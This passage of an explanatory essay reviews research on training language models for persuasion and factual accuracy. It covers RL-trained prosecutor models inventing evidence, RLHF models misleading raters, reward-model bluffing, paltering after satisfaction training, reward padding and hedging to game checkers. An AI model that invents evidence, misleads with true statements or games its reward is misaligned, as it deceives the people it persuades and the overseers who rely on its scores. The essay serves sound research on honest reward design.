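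*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) notes that little systematic work has compared training for truth with training for persuasion. In what looks like an earlier version of the same project, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. One tournament kept the instructions that won debates, and a separate one kept those that led the judge to the right answer. With one of the smaller models, instructions that won more debates also tended to produce more accurate verdicts. But a debater's opponent has read the same story and can point out a false claim, while a voter talking to a campaign's chatbot usually has no such help.

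Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) come closest to joint training in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, and a larger model played a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade the juror that the defendant was guilty, and the juror stated a probability of conviction after each turn.

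With a reward for persuasion alone, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved a sceptical juror by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49 before training. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers then added a penalty:

$$R = \text{change in belief} + 0.1F - 0.3M.$$

Here $F$ rewards the correct output format, and $M$ is the number of the 11 forbidden strategies that the prosecutor used. Four of the 11 distort the facts, including false information and misrepresentation, and seven are coercive, such as threats or insisting that the juror change their mind.

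This is a weighted sum, so inventing evidence benefits the prosecutor only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. But the penalty is the same however often the prosecutor uses a strategy, so once it has invented one witness, it can invent nine more without a further penalty. The study's main measure would not reflect the extra witnesses either, because it counts how many different strategies appear in a trial.

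After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut the number of forbidden strategies by 57 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. Persuasion still rose, by 27 and 26 per cent, but much less than without the penalty. Most of the drop in forbidden strategies was in coercion, while false and misleading claims were harder to remove.

The trade-off improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini had persuaded without any forbidden strategy, and then trained them with the penalty. Use of forbidden strategies fell by 72 and 60 per cent, while persuasion rose by 31 and 49 per cent. When the fine-tuned models were instead rewarded for persuasion alone, they soon went back to forbidden strategies, and their written reasoning sometimes identified which ones were prohibited.

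The ability to recognise false claims was not enough either. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained to recognise invented evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but they also needed a reason to avoid false claims. When the reward was only for persuasion, they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. This is discouraging for developers who hope that a better-informed model will persuade more honestly.

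Because the juror is simulated, these results are limited evidence about people. False information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most closely linked with larger changes in the juror's belief, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues, after accounting for the total number of claims, found no sign that false claims persuaded people better. Logical appeals were also linked with larger changes, so even this juror could be persuaded by legitimate means. The same model played the juror, assigned the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutor could learn what that model misses.

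Wei and colleagues plot a Pareto frontier between persuasion and the number of forbidden strategies, which doesn't directly measure accuracy. A claim counts as invented if it isn't in the list of evidence, even if it is true, and a reply gets no credit for accurate claims. Their main comparison uses a single penalty weight of 0.3. The points on the graph differ in starting model, instructions and length of training, so they don't show how much persuasion a developer would lose by increasing the penalty slightly.

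## Can raters spot a false claim as easily as a harmful one?

The railway example assumed that a developer could measure accuracy perfectly. Anthropic, Meta and the Safe RLHF group based their harmlessness scores on the judgements of people who read the replies. Accuracy is harder to score this way, because a reader can usually tell from the reply alone that it explains how to pick a lock, but not whether unemployment fell by 2 per cent or by 4. The accuracy reward is therefore the weakest point of the comparison between the two conflicts.

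False claims are harder to spot than harmful ones, but the difference is one of degree. Safe RLHF's trained annotators agreed on which of two replies was safer only about two-thirds of the time, so judging harm isn't easy either. Some harm also comes from false claims, such as a wrong dose of medicine, and a rater who doesn't notice the error could miss the harm.

### What Anthropic's raters missed

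Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they expected little fact-checking and got little. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though a dead link is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect.

A reward model trained on such choices can learn the same weakness. The researchers tested theirs on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better reply 86 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 75 per cent that another group had reported for people. But it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time preferring a thorough, well-written but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance.

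In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have found the answer on a government website and says there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply, so training a policy on its scores would reward bluffing.

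Anthropic's researchers wrote the bad answer themselves, so it was probably unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which contained only model-written text. The example doesn't show how often the same mistake affected the policy.

Other evidence from the project is more encouraging. RLHF raised large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to their instruction to raters to reward honest replies. However, they used a multiple-choice version of the test, and a model could get better at picking a true answer from a list while still inventing figures in a long reply.

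The researchers did not make honesty a main focus of the project because they believed that methods other than pure human feedback might teach it better. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. That describes judgements about offensiveness well, but not factual questions such as the number of electors. They also point out that many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement at all.

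### Wrong answers that look right

Raters who try hard to find errors can still miss them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

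The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Raters' overall error rate, before | Overall error rate, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
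|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. The models had learned to quote selectively from the passage and to invent more plausible evidence, including statistics. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests.

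In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast serious doubt on the experiment. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passages at all, so it couldn't score answers on whether they were right. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

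The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they withheld the full passages but kept the other changes, the policy did little better than chance. But it no longer got worse as its reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning also made a difference.

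Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original researchers defended the missing passage as realistic, because people checking a model's work often have limited information too. Even so, the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

Two findings remain useful for a developer who wants an accuracy reward. The first is that raters approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers in the reading task even before RLHF, so the flaws in the reinforcement learning don't affect this result. People can do this work if they have enough time, since raters without a time limit established the correct answers. The second comes from the rerun, which suggests that training can improve correctness when both the policy and the reward model have the evidence. A reward model that scores a political message without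 looking anything up lacks the evidence it needs, as did the one that was not given the passage.

### Checking claims one at a time

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the known correct answers. These models became better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled raters far less often. A political message has no known correct answer, but a developer can get closer to one by searching for evidence instead of relying on the rater's impression.

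The usual method works much like the fact-checking in the persuasion experiments. A language model splits the reply into small claims and checks each one against web search results. For example, it would check the two claims in "the line opened in 1994 and carries 40,000 people a day" separately. A formula then combines the results into a single score.

Until recently this took too long for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every reply the policy writes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time from about two minutes per reply to less than five seconds by checking all the claims at once. Their reward, developed at Meta, is

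$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + w_d \log(1+F) + w_r B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance, with weights $w_d$ and $w_r$.

The extra terms are there because accuracy alone is easy to exploit. A reply with one correct fact is just as accurate as a reply with fifty, and much easier to get right. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is the same padding as in the railway example, but here the model learned to do it by itself.

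The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of the reward and tested each resulting model on six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o also compared each model's replies with those of the original model, and the last column of the table gives the results.

| Reward terms | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Unsupported claims per reply | Preferred to original |
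|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | n/a |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The models in this experiment scored better without saying less. Even rewarding accuracy alone increased the number of supported claims, but it made the replies less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred the original model's. Adding the relevance term fixed this and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Simply fine-tuning the model on its most accurate replies, however, cut the number of supported claims by a quarter.

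One reason may be the 1 in the denominator. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short replies. A single true claim scores 0.5 and nine true claims score 0.9. A reply with no checkable claims scores zero, so a model can't score well by being vague.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) took a stricter approach in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole reply and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. In long replies from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent.

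When this model wrote biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of the drop was in incorrect claims, which fell from about 21 to 5, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also learned to admit ignorance, declining to answer 55.2 per cent of one set of short questions. It got 40.2 per cent of the rest right, up from 22.3 per cent. These benefits depended on a strong enough KL penalty. With a weaker one, the model made few errors because its replies were short and uninformative.

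The same researchers also tried a reward from a language model that rated overall quality, as a human rater might. The share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Replacing human raters with an AI therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the AI looks for evidence.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats the two rewards as representative of reinforcement learning for factual accuracy, but they would have very different effects on a persuasive model. The next table applies both rewards to the four railway replies, using only the accuracy term of Meta's reward.

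| Reply | True claims | Share true | Meta's accuracy term | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| B | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0 |
| D | 18 of 30 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0 |

Meta's term ranks B first because B contains much more true information than A and only one error. Only A receives the all-or-nothing reward. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, a reply with five claims has a 77 per cent chance of being error-free, and a reply with 20 claims has a 36 per cent chance. The most persuasive conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. By the same arithmetic, about one such conversation in 3,000 would receive the reward, so the policy would have almost no successes to learn from.

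Neither team rewarded persuasion, so these calculations only suggest what might happen. Neither relied on people to check its results, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 to have a person check one long reply. They tested their final models with a different version of the claim checker from the one used in training, which gives some protection against a policy that has only learned to satisfy one checker.

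### True claims that mislead

A reply can leave its reader with a false belief even if a claim checker approves every sentence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of someone who says "I have never lost a game of chess", which is also true of a person who has never played. It also describes cherry-picking, or choosing evidence that suggests a misleading trend. For example, a model writing for a campaigner could name three railway projects that finished under budget and leave out twenty that didn't.

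*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. Logic-based checkers miss such content because they accept any claim that follows validly from true premises.

Splitting a reply into claims can make this worse. Suppose a reply says that the railway opened and then unemployment fell. A checker could confirm both events, but most readers would also conclude that the railway created jobs, which neither claim states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting a text may preserve its truth but lose what it implies. It also describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because the gains in accuracy come with added noise.

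The order and emphasis of true claims can mislead too. If a reply describes the railway's benefits in four paragraphs and its cost in half a sentence, the share of true claims is the same as if it had covered both equally.

Training can encourage this kind of deception. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. Their example is an adviser who says a fund has historically produced strong returns but doesn't mention the high risks. In a simulated shop, an assistant could see some or all of the products' features, while the shopper could see only the prices. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

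After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of replies got the top satisfaction rating, but the assistant also misled shoppers far more often. When Llama 3 8B had information that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed otherwise in 67.9 per cent of cases, up from 11.8 per cent. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more common. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of shoppers' decisions, holding the other kinds constant. For paltering, the loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while for claims without evidence it stayed at a little over 0.5. A claim checker would target the claims without evidence, which were the less harmful of the two after RLHF.

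In another of their tests, adding a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to prompts similarly raised paltering by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0 to 19 per cent of replies. This is relevant to models that argue for a campaign, because they always take a side.

Human raters are a poor remedy because they often disagree about what is misleading. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label paltering and three other kinds of misleading language, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model matched the majority's label 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the majority's label is weak evidence of the right answer when raters agree so little.

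Some claims can't be checked, and the two training methods treat them differently. Fliggy's hotel negotiator told a manager that several nearby hotels had already lowered their prices. Meta's reward would penalize this claim unless the search found evidence for it. The all-or-nothing reward would penalize it only if a document contradicted it, and no public document is likely to record what unnamed hotels charged that week. A persuasive model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could therefore learn to prefer claims that nobody has written about.

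Meta's method extracts only claims classed as verifiable, so predictions ("The new line will bring this town back to life") and value judgements ("our region deserves better") would not affect the score. Political arguments depend heavily on both, so a model that loses reward for doubtful facts could move towards confident forecasts.

### Where accuracy allows a firmer limit

Accuracy still has one important advantage over harmlessness, because raters who disagree about a factual claim can often look up the answer. Whether a reply counts as harmful depends partly on a written policy. When OpenAI began to allow general information about illicit behaviour, an overview of how thieves steal cars became acceptable even though its wording hadn't changed. A new policy wouldn't affect whether a reply gave the correct unemployment rate for last year.

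Some claims can be checked almost mechanically. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and tests them with a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A developer could set a strict rule for claims of this kind, such as allowing no figure that contradicts the official statistics, and reject any reply that breaks it.

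For other claims, the developer can at least measure how often the checker is wrong. Suppose that a share $a$ of a model's claims are true, and that the checker passes a share $s$ of the true claims and catches a share $t$ of the false ones. The measured accuracy is then

$$m = as + (1-a)(1-t).$$

If the checker passes 95 per cent of true claims and catches 80 per cent of false ones, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent gets a measured accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Professional fact-checkers can estimate these two rates, $s$ and $t$, by investigating a sample of claims with no time limit. The developer can then calculate which measured accuracy corresponds to the limit they want. By contrast, Safe RLHF could compare its cost model only with annotators' labels, and when annotators disagree about harm, there may be no further fact to settle the matter.

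Training can make these estimates out of date. Suppose the policy gradually learns to make the kinds of false claims that the checker misses, until the checker catches only half of all false claims. True accuracy could then fall to 85 per cent while measured accuracy rose slightly, to just over 88 per cent. To detect this, the fact-checkers need to sample new claims throughout training. Bai and colleagues found the same over-optimisation with their reward model, but here a careful investigation can reveal it.

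A firm limit of this kind covers only literal truth. A developer would have to measure what people believe after reading a reply to find out whether its true claims misled them. Persuasion researchers already question people before and after a conversation, and could add a factual question, such as what share of past railway projects went over budget. If people's answers became less accurate afterwards, the reply misled them, even if every claim in it passed the checker.

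## Do persuasion and accuracy conflict on every prompt?

Even with a perfect fact-checker, a developer would need to know how often making a reply more accurate makes it less persuasive. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a minority of requests, since most requests, such as those for recipes or summaries, aren't dangerous. But persuasion and accuracy can conflict in any reply that makes factual claims, and the most persuasive replies make a lot of them.

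### A conflict inside the reply

Llama 2's developers could tag risky prompts before training because the danger was usually clear from the request. A request to argue for a new railway line doesn't show where persuasion and accuracy will conflict. The conflict arises as the model writes, whenever it could use either a modest true figure or an impressive false one. Suppose that each claim independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being more persuasive in a false version than in the true one. A reply with one claim then has a 5 per cent chance of involving a conflict, while a reply with 25 claims has a 72 per cent chance of involving at least one.

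Whether persuasion and accuracy conflict also depends on the audience. When Wei and colleagues trained a model to prosecute historical trials, it invented evidence in 73 per cent of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all after training against a sceptical one. The trials came from the same collection, so a tag based only on the case would have missed the difference.

The contrast with harmlessness is only partial, because a helpful reply can also contain one dangerous detail. This is why OpenAI's safe-completions training evaluates the reply instead of the request. Conflicts over single claims are often easier to fix. A model can correct one false figure and keep the rest of its argument, but it can't make a murder plan harmless with a small edit.

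Sorting prompts can still help with persuasion if the developer sorts them by the position that the model has to defend.

### Supported, contested and false positions

Some positions, such as the view that astronauts landed on the moon, are supported by enough accurate claims that a reply can be both convincing and accurate. A model might still exaggerate when defending them, but it can be convincing without doing so.

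Other questions are contested, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Fact-checking can't settle this one because the answer depends partly on values and disputed forecasts. Both sides can cite true claims, so a reply can be convincing and accurate until the model runs out of persuasive claims that are true. An accurate reply can also be one-sided. David Rand, a senior author of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

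When a prompt asks the model to argue for a false position, such as that the moon landings were faked, the model can persuade only by inventing evidence or arranging true facts so that they mislead. If accuracy covers the reply's overall message as well as each sentence, no reply can be accurate and also convince the reader, so the best reply may be to decline or to argue the other side. The corresponding case in helpfulness and harmlessness training is a request for help with a clearly harmful act.

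Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of policy stances, so their results mostly concern contested positions, and evidence about false positions has to come from other sources.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with a model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automatic fact-checker classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant defending a falsehood.

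The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards trained away, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment also used the standard version, but the instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100.

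| Model and instruction | Belief, arguing for | Belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the models were allowed to invent evidence, they were about as good at promoting false theories as at refuting them, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than 60 per cent but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one.

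The average shift in belief over both directions fell by more than a third, from about 12.4 points in the second experiment to 7.8 in the third. Most of the drop was on the false positions, where a developer would probably welcome it, so the average alone overstates the conflict between persuasion and accuracy.

A limit on average accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose a model must argue the well-supported side on three-quarters of its prompts and the false side on the rest. At the error rates from the second experiment, about 9 per cent of its claims overall would be false, which meets a limit of 10 per cent. But nearly a quarter of its claims for false positions would be false. This is again safety compensation, but between kinds of prompt, and a separate limit for each kind would prevent it.

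The instruction reduced the effect in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not try to promote it and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the effect was about 64 per cent as large as the standard version's. By a rough calculation, a little over half of the total reduction came from this weaker persuasion and the rest from the conversations in which the model didn't comply.

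Belief still rose by 4.6 points, and the few remaining false claims probably don't explain all of it. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, close to the overall averages. Those conversations may have involved theories with more truth in them. But if using only accurate claims doesn't weaken the case much, the instruction may have done more than remove false ones, for instance by leading the model to add caveats or argue less forcefully.

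The researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they compared its participants with samples they had recruited earlier. The new participants were about 11 years younger on average, though age did not reliably predict who changed their mind. The study also excluded firm believers and sceptics, who might respond differently.

In the fourth experiment, four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41 per cent of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82 per cent false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89 per cent. The most persuasive of the three therefore had the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause.

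GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. A model can therefore sort positions on its own, much as a chat model learns to recognise dangerous requests without Llama 2's tags.

### Whether truth has a head start

If true positions were easier to argue for, a reward for persuasion would by itself favour them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Each question had two options, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued at random for the right or the wrong one. People chose its answer 89 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

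People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. Compared with them, participants were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Claude's arguments moved people about as far in either direction. Truth seemed to have a big advantage because most people leaned towards the right answer before Claude said anything.

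*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions that people got right only about half the time. Arguing for the truth gave an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answer. Many voters are that confident about a familiar moral question, but few are about a railway line's budget.

Accuracy can make a model more persuasive over repeated conversations if people find out whether it was right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with an accurate record 67 per cent of the time and one with an inaccurate record 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the inaccurate model at least as often as the accurate one, 48 per cent of the time against 38 per cent. Readers of a campaign message seldom find out soon afterwards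 whether it was accurate, so training a model on their reactions is unlikely to teach it to be accurate.

### The missing test on political issues

No published study appears to have compared persuasion with and without an accuracy instruction on ordinary political issues. The closest experiments tested different instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, and it became no more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple prompt with one that asked for factual information, on the minimum wage and on university fees for undocumented students. The choice of prompt made a difference, but not a uniform one. A prompt that asks for facts also differs from one that forbids false claims.

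A study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, suggests that an instruction to be truthful wouldn't work equally well for every contested position. In their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia quotes them as warning of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", which they link to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

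If that explanation is right, a single penalty for false claims would favour one political side even though it treats every claim alike. A model with less reliable material for the other side would have to make fewer claims for it, and would probably persuade fewer people. A developer could reduce the gap by giving the model search results for both sides before it writes.

### Hedging as the new refusal

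One parallel with the earlier projects does hold. Just as a chat model can score well on harmlessness by refusing, a persuasive model can get a nearly perfect accuracy score by making only a few safe claims or by hedging every claim. A developer who rewards harmlessness or accuracy has to penalize these shortcuts.

If training also rewards persuasion, a model loses reward by saying little, because responses with more factual claims tend to be more persuasive. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a model instructed to make no factual claims was substantially less persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models out-persuaded people, including professional canvassers and championship debaters, but after coaching, the human experts could tie with a model that had to write at human speed and length. The experiment limited the amount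 of text rather than the number of claims, but it suggests that a model loses much of its advantage when it says less.

Hedged wording may reduce persuasion far less. Liu and colleagues counted words such as "maybe" and "probably" in the quiz conversations and found no link between their frequency and how often people complied. Words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", did predict compliance. These correlations don't show what would happen if a developer made a model hedge more. But if hedging barely reduces persuasion, a reward for persuasion won't discourage hedging. A model could write that the railway "may create up to 50,000 jobs", which is almost impossible to refute and could persuade nearly as well as a firm promise.

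A developer could price hedging directly by treating each hedge as a stated probability. A common rule, the Brier score, penalises a claim by

$$(q - x)^2,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the wording conveys, and $x$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim with a 95 per cent chance of being true, wording that suggests even odds has an expected penalty of 0.25, and wording that suggests 95 per cent has one of about 0.05. For a claim that is only 60 per cent likely, presenting it as certain has an expected penalty of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the honest 60 per cent. The rule therefore penalises needless hedging and overconfidence alike. It doesn't penalise leaving a claim out, so the developer would still need the persuasion reward, or a reward for detail like Meta's, to discourage silence. It also requires a judge that can turn "may" and "up to" into numbers, and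 readers disagree about what such words mean.

Models don't always make far fewer checkable claims when asked to be accurate. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate and persuasive, its conversations contained an average of 12.0 checkable claims about the theory, compared with 12.6 without the instruction. But they changed only the prompt. Anthropic's first policies became evasive after many rounds of reinforcement learning, which gives a model far more opportunity to learn that caution is rewarded.

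### Whose interest the reply serves

When Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better reply, they were judging replies written for them, so a bad reply usually earned the model less reward. A persuasive reply often serves someone other than the reader, such as a campaigner or company that assigns the position. The reader contributes only a change of opinion, and a reward based on that change is just as high if the reader would later regret it.

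Readers' approval is a weak safeguard against misleading models. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the model that promoted theories above the one that refuted them for the strength of its arguments and the amount of new information it gave. The promoting model also raised their trust in AI more. A developer who added a reward for reader satisfaction could therefore reward the more misleading model.

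Telling readers about the assigned position seems to work better, at least in politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers had picked issues on which earlier participants were easy to persuade, so the reduction might be smaller on other issues. Still, the result suggests that some of a chatbot's influence depends on readers not knowing what it has been told to do.

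The result was weaker in shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that people chose a sponsored product about 61 per cent of the time when a chat model promoted it. Adding a "Sponsored" label and warning people that the model would promote some products lowered this only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The label may have had less effect because people can learn from it that someone has paid, but not what instructions the model is following.

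The shopping study also supports a more favourable view of persuasion. When offered the choice of keeping their product or taking cash, participants whom the model had persuaded valued their product at least as much as those who had chosen more freely. Persuasion that serves a company's interest doesn't have to harm customers, who may like what it recommends.

The case for persuasion is stronger when the position is true. Someone who gives up a false conspiracy theory is better informed, no matter who set up the conversation. In the quiz, people who heard arguments for the right answers got more of them right and so earned more, because the researchers paid for each correct answer. Some people also want to be persuaded, as when a smoker asks a model to talk them into quitting. In such cases the model helps the person it persuades.

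This argument covers well-supported positions but helps little with contested ones, where people who know all the facts still disagree about which opinion would serve the reader. It also doesn't excuse false claims made in a good cause. When the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, almost 12 per cent of its supporting claims were false, so some participants may have moved towards the truth for bad reasons and could move back if they later discovered the errors.

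Because of this difference in interests, the second reward has a different purpose in each case. In Anthropic's project, the helpfulness reward already served the user's interests, and the harmlessness reward added protection for the user and everyone else. A reward for changing opinions serves the interests of whoever assigned the position, so the accuracy reward may be the only part of the total reward that protects the reader. Whoever sets the weight of the accuracy reward often gains from setting it low.
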